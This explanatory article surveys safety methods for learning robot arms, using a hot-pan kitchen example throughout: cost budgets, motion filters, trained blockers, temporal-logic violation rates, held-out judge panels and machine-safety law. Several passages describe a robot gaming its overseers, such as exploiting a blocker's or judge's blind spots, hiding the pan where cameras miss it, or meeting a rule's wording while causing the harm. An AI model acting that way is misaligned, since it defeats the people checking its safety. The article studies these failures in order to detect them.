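$$\text{maximise}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{j,t}\Big] \le d_j \;\;\text{for } j = 1,\dots,m$$

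Here $m$ is the number of kinds of harm and $d_j$ is the budget for kind $j$. This setup is a constrained Markov decision process. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the training method SafeVLA applies it to vision-language-action models.

Suppose the arm's fast route has a reward of 10 and its careful route 6, and the pan knocks over the plastic bottle in 20% of runs on the fast route and 5% on the careful one. If the designer allows knocks in 8% of runs, the best policy takes the fast route in a fifth of runs ($0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 8\%$). Programs usually find such a policy by multiplying the knock rate by a number $\lambda$ and subtracting the result from the reward. They raise $\lambda$ when the knock rate is above the limit and lower it when the rate is below. Here $\lambda$ settles at about 27, where the two routes have the same reward after the penalty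 ($10 - 0.2\lambda = 6 - 0.05\lambda$). The designer still has to decide how many knocks are tolerable, but the program finds the right penalty.

The budget limits the average over all runs, so the arm still takes the dangerous route in one run out of five. A much tighter budget makes the robot idle in most runs. If the designer allows knocks in only 2% of runs, the best policy takes the careful route 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the pan on the hob. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes current methods as often leaving some violations in place or making the robot too cautious.

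*SafeVLA* (2025) reports that its method cut the total cost of safety violations by about 84% compared with the previous best method, with a slightly higher success rate. Besides setting the training objective, engineers define what counts as unsafe, set up situations likely to provoke unsafe behaviour, and test the trained robot in many scenarios. In a later comparison on five sets of tasks, *ShieldVLA* reports costs 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. Those figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned SafeVLA as carefully as their own.

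A low cost can also mean that the robot never got far enough to do harm, so *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports the length of each attempt and whether the robot finished. The paper tests SafeVLA's trained policies on fetching, picking up and finding objects.

Costs are easy to calculate in a simulator, which registers every contact. In a real kitchen, somebody has to measure them, and a robot that learns from costs has to cause some harm first. *ShieldVLA* gets its safety scores from a model that takes in images and text and applies a written scoring guide. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains with costs that a world model estimates, so the robot can learn from predicted accidents. Both methods reduce the need to cause and measure real harm, but they make safety depend on a learned model, which can be wrong in the same ways as a learned model that judges success.

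### A filter that overrides the policy

A safety filter checks each command from the policy while the robot moves. It predicts where the command would lead and substitutes another if the arm would leave a region that engineers have defined as safe. This calculation does not depend on the supervisor's approval. *VLSA* (2025) adds such a filter to vision-language-action models without retraining them. It argues that training alone makes safety a soft objective, because nothing enforces a boundary once the robot is at work.

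The calculation depends on a physical model. Suppose the arm carries the pan towards the plastic bottle at 0.3 metres a second, and the model assumes that the arm can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.3^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.045 \text{ m}$$

The filter therefore lets the arm continue until the gap is 4.5 cm, then brakes. If the pan is full and the arm can brake only half as hard, it needs 9 cm to stop and hits the bottle at about 0.2 metres a second. Engineers can add a safety margin, but a wider margin blocks more harmless motions.

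Some filters come with a proof. They use a control barrier function $h$, a formula that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and allow a command $u$ in state $x$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is how fast $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number chosen by the engineers. The closer the arm gets to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it can go no further. If the arm starts in the safe region and the model of its motion is exact, it stays there whatever the policy outputs. Wan and colleagues point out that a neural network trained to approximate such a function has this guarantee only after a separate check, which was not done in the experiments with one well-known method.

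Other filters calculate where the robot could end up. Wan and colleagues describe one in which every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop. If the sensors show that no new plan is safe, the robot finishes the last plan it verified and stops. Thumm and Althoff's filter lets a robot arm move only if it could stop before a nearby person came within its range. In simulation, the arm learned its task better with this filter, because serious collisions no longer cut its practice short.

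*SafeLoop* (2026) describes a wrapper that rolls the robot back when a situation looks risky. Across 24 simulated tasks, it reduced the average share of runs with hazards to the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7% for a version of OpenVLA, with a similar success rate. In a separate comparison, a simpler method that also backtracks had fewer body hazards than SafeLoop (4.4% against 5.2%) but more object hazards (9.9% against 6.8%), so a buyer who saw only one of these figures could choose the wrong method for their kitchen.

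These filters won't prevent a fire if the model covers only collisions, because the arm can set a hot pan on a towel without colliding with anything. Some newer filters learn from camera images which situations count as failures, and use a world model to predict which actions would make failure unavoidable. They can cover hazards that are hard to describe with geometry. But Wan and colleagues report that tests of this approach with part of the scene hidden found errors both in estimating the current situation and in predicting what came next.

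### A blocker trained on vetoes

A person can also teach a program by example which actions to block. In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders and colleagues had a person spend about four hours watching a program learn to play Atari games and stopping it whenever it was about to do something they had defined as a catastrophe. They then trained a second network, the blocker, to imitate those vetoes and take over from the person.

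When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the blocker prevented all of them without hindering the program's learning. With more complex catastrophes, it reduced the number but didn't eliminate them, because the program found situations where the blocker was wrong. A robot trained on a learned judge's scores finds that judge's errors in a similar way. Saunders and colleagues also concluded that their method would need too much human labour in more demanding settings. If a hazard comes up once in 1,000 actions, for instance, a supervisor has to judge about a million actions to collect 1,000 examples of it.

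A blocker doesn't get tired, so it helps when a supervisor approves almost anything by the fiftieth request. But it learns only from hazards the supervisor noticed. If the supervisor has never vetoed putting the pan behind the kettle, the blocker will let the arm put it there.

### Separate scores for success and safety

Designers also need to check whether these measures worked. Checking each moment of a run separately isn't always enough, because many hazards depend on the order of events. For example, a gripper that has held raw chicken must be washed before it touches a clean bowl. *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that several recent safety tests mainly check one moment at a time, which makes rules about order hard to express.

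Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, write their rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One rule is

$$\Box\,(\text{released} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{settled})$$

The square means "always" and the diamond "eventually", so every time the robot lets go of an object, the object must eventually come to rest. Other rules require a steady grip until release, or a clear space before the robot puts something down. A program checks each rule at every moment of a run. After a violation, it waits until the robot recovers, then resumes checking, so it can count repeated violations.

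The researchers divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. Suppose one policy sets the pan down in 100 runs, and the pan rolls or tips in 4 of them. Another policy gets stuck in 90 of 100 runs and sets the pan down in the other 10, and the pan rolls or tips in 2 of those. The second policy's violation rate is 0.2, five times the first policy's 0.04, although it would look safer if they only counted violations.

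They tested seven policies on two sets of simulated tasks, though not every policy on both. On RoboCasa365, which has kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 29–42% of its runs. On LIBERO, which has simpler tabletop tasks, the range was 3–27%. Failed runs broke 1.7 to 7 times as many rules per occasion as successful ones, but successful runs broke some too. In plating and serving tasks, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per occasion, above the overall average of 0.06.

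Huang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that the most capable policies are often the least safe. On LIBERO, more successful policies broke far fewer rules per occasion, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, the correlation between success and violations was +0.66, which could easily be chance with only five policies. The results do show that a success rate can't replace a safety score.

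A safety score can't stand in for a success rate either. As a side experiment, the researchers added safety instructions to the prompt of one policy, which they tested in kitchens it had not trained in:

| Prompt | Task success | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| With a short safety reminder | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| With a long list of safety rules | 6.9% | 65.1% |

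The last column alone shows a modest improvement, although the robot had almost stopped completing tasks. The researchers call the result exploratory, and the policy may simply have responded poorly to prompts unlike those in its training.

Huang and colleagues' program reads the exact position of every object from the simulator. On a real robot, it would have to rely on sensors, which make mistakes and can miss a hidden towel just as the supervisor does.

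### Clean completion

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure of success on a real robot arm. A run is a clean completion if the robot finishes the task, leaves everything stable, hits nothing, touches no wrong or extra object, and makes no unnecessary recovery. Putting the pan on the slab after knocking over the bottle would count as a completion but not a clean one.

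The researchers studied how to choose examples for a robot to imitate. Their reward model scores videos of possible runs, and the obvious method is to pick the run with the highest score. They added an auditor, a second model that estimates the risk that a high score is wrong. They trained it on simulated runs for which they had both a world model's predicted video and a record of what actually happened. The selected run replaces the existing example only if its predicted score is clearly better and the auditor's risk estimate is low.

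For the real arm, they recorded 60 groups of five runs, in which it pushed a block or moved cups. Each method chose one run from each group:

| | Highest reward | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 45 of 60 (75%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Completed it cleanly | 35 of 60 (58%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

With the auditor, two more runs reached the goal and seven more reached it without a fault, so the number that reached it with some fault fell from 10 to 5. In one group, the reward model preferred a run in which the arm pushed the block over the line but hit an obstacle. The auditor rated that run as risky, so it did not replace the existing example, a run that finished without a collision.

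Kong and colleagues judged completion from the videos themselves, and 60 choices is a small sample. They also did not retrain the arm on the chosen runs, so the experiment measures the quality of the examples, not what a robot would learn from them. They did retrain policies in simulation, where those that learned from audited examples succeeded in 76.3% of attempts, compared with 74.2% for those that learned from examples chosen by reward alone. These figures don't measure how cleanly the policies worked.

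### Human approval with a physical check

Physical checks can also be combined with human approval, with each used for what it does better. *MOTIO* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent watches videos of people at work and writes programs for a humanoid robot. The agent runs each program in a physics simulator and revises it. People judge whether the motion looks right and serves its purpose, while measurements of the simulated objects show whether the intended physical event happened.

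When the robot learned to use a stapler, human reviewers asked it to press with its palm and withdraw its hand more naturally. The simulator separately checked that the palm stayed in contact with the stapler while the other hand held the paper. When the robot learned to clamp an object in a vise, the program measured how far the jaws had closed, then checked that the object stayed put after the robot let go. A reviewer watching a video could easily mistake a loose clamp for a tight one.

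For the screw-tightening task, the measurements also covered a possible hazard, unintended contact. Its peak force fell from 24 newtons in the first version to zero in the version people approved. Most of the other checks measure whether the task worked, and nearly all of them ran in simulation. Checks can also simplify the task. In the stapler task, for example, the simulator joins the sheets once the right contacts have lasted 30 milliseconds, without modelling a metal staple bending through paper.

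With the hot pan, the supervisor could judge whether the chosen place is convenient, while a heat sensor under the pan checks the surface and a scale in the slab checks that the slab carries the pan's full weight. The supervisor would then not have to judge things that can't be determined from the camera.

### Judges the robot never trained on

If a learned judge supplies the reward, its scores will usually rise during training whether or not the robot improves. Wan and colleagues propose a test for this. Engineers score the robot at the start and end of training with the judge it trained on, then score it again with a panel of judges it never trained on. They divide one gain by the other:

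$$\text{share of the gain confirmed} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training judge}}}$$

Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and the panel's rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The gains are 0.40 and 0.10, and $0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25$, so the panel confirms a quarter of the apparent gain. The panel confirms all of the gain if the ratio is 1 and none if it is 0. A negative ratio means the robot got worse in the panel's view while its reward rose.

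The ratio is unreliable when the training judge's gain is small. If the gain is 0.01 by that judge's scores and 0.03 by the panel's, the ratio is 3, which could be pure noise. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both gains alongside the ratio. They also suggest giving the panel the runs that the training judge passed at each stage of training, and recording the share it rejects. If that share grows, the robot may be learning to exploit its judge.

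Wan and colleagues describe research on language models in which a weak judge reported gains that an independent panel did not confirm, and the gap between their assessments grew during training. The test has only been proposed for robots, although the simulators and training programs it needs are publicly available.

The test fails if all the judges share a blind spot. Suppose every judge watches the counter through the same camera, and the arm learns to put the pan on the hidden towel. The training judge and the panel might both report a gain of 0.40, giving a ratio of 1, even though the robot had become more dangerous.

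Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve this. When three judges each pass 20% of bad runs, only 0.8% get past all three if their mistakes are independent, but 20% do if they all miss the same runs. At least one judge therefore needs different evidence, such as a heat sensor's reading or what a person sees behind the kettle after the run. Wan and colleagues also suggest having people label runs from the start and end of training in the same way, to see whether the judge's error rate has risen. This would reveal the mistakes the judges share only if those people could see the towel.

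### Who approved the rules?

People approved all these safeguards too. Someone chose the 8% budget for knocks, drew the edge of the safe region and decided how long an object may take to settle. If nobody thought of towels when setting these limits, every check can miss a towel for the same reason the supervisor can.

But a robot can't influence a rule set in advance the way it can influence approval on the spot. Huang and colleagues drew on a US workplace-safety manual and the US Food Code when they chose their categories of hazard. Moving the kettle can change what the supervisor approves, but not what those documents require. A rule can also use evidence that the supervisor doesn't have, such as a contact force, and engineers can measure its mistakes. Wan and colleagues describe a tool for attacking robots in simulation that reports how often its own danger rule is triggered without an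 attack, which was in 2 of 50 runs for the one policy tested.

Rules lose some of this advantage when a robot trains on them, because it can learn to satisfy the wording without avoiding the harm. A robot that loses reward whenever the pan touches the bottle might learn to push the bottle aside with its elbow. Engineers can catch this more easily if they keep some rules for testing only, just as they keep some judges out of training.

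### What safety standards require

Under machine safety standards and laws, an operator's consent is not proof of safety. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires robot makers and the companies that install robots to assess the risks, reduce them through design and protective measures, and verify that those measures work. It is more explicit than the previous version about how reliable safety functions, such as a protective stop, must be, and it now includes guidance on contact between people and robots that used to be in a separate document. The standard doesn't cover a home kitchen robot.

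The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is a binding law that applies from January 2027. Before selling a machine, manufacturers must assess its risks, meet a list of essential safety requirements and document how they did so. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its control system must keep it within a defined task and space. An independent body must also assess certain products that use a self-changing machine-learning system to perform a safety function.

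Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what a supervisor can understand, notice and stop. The Machinery Regulation puts more of the burden on the manufacturer, who has to consider foreseeable hazards before any supervisor is involved. For a robot that handles hot pans, those hazards would include flammable things on the counter, even if no supervisor had ever rejected a pan placement because of them.
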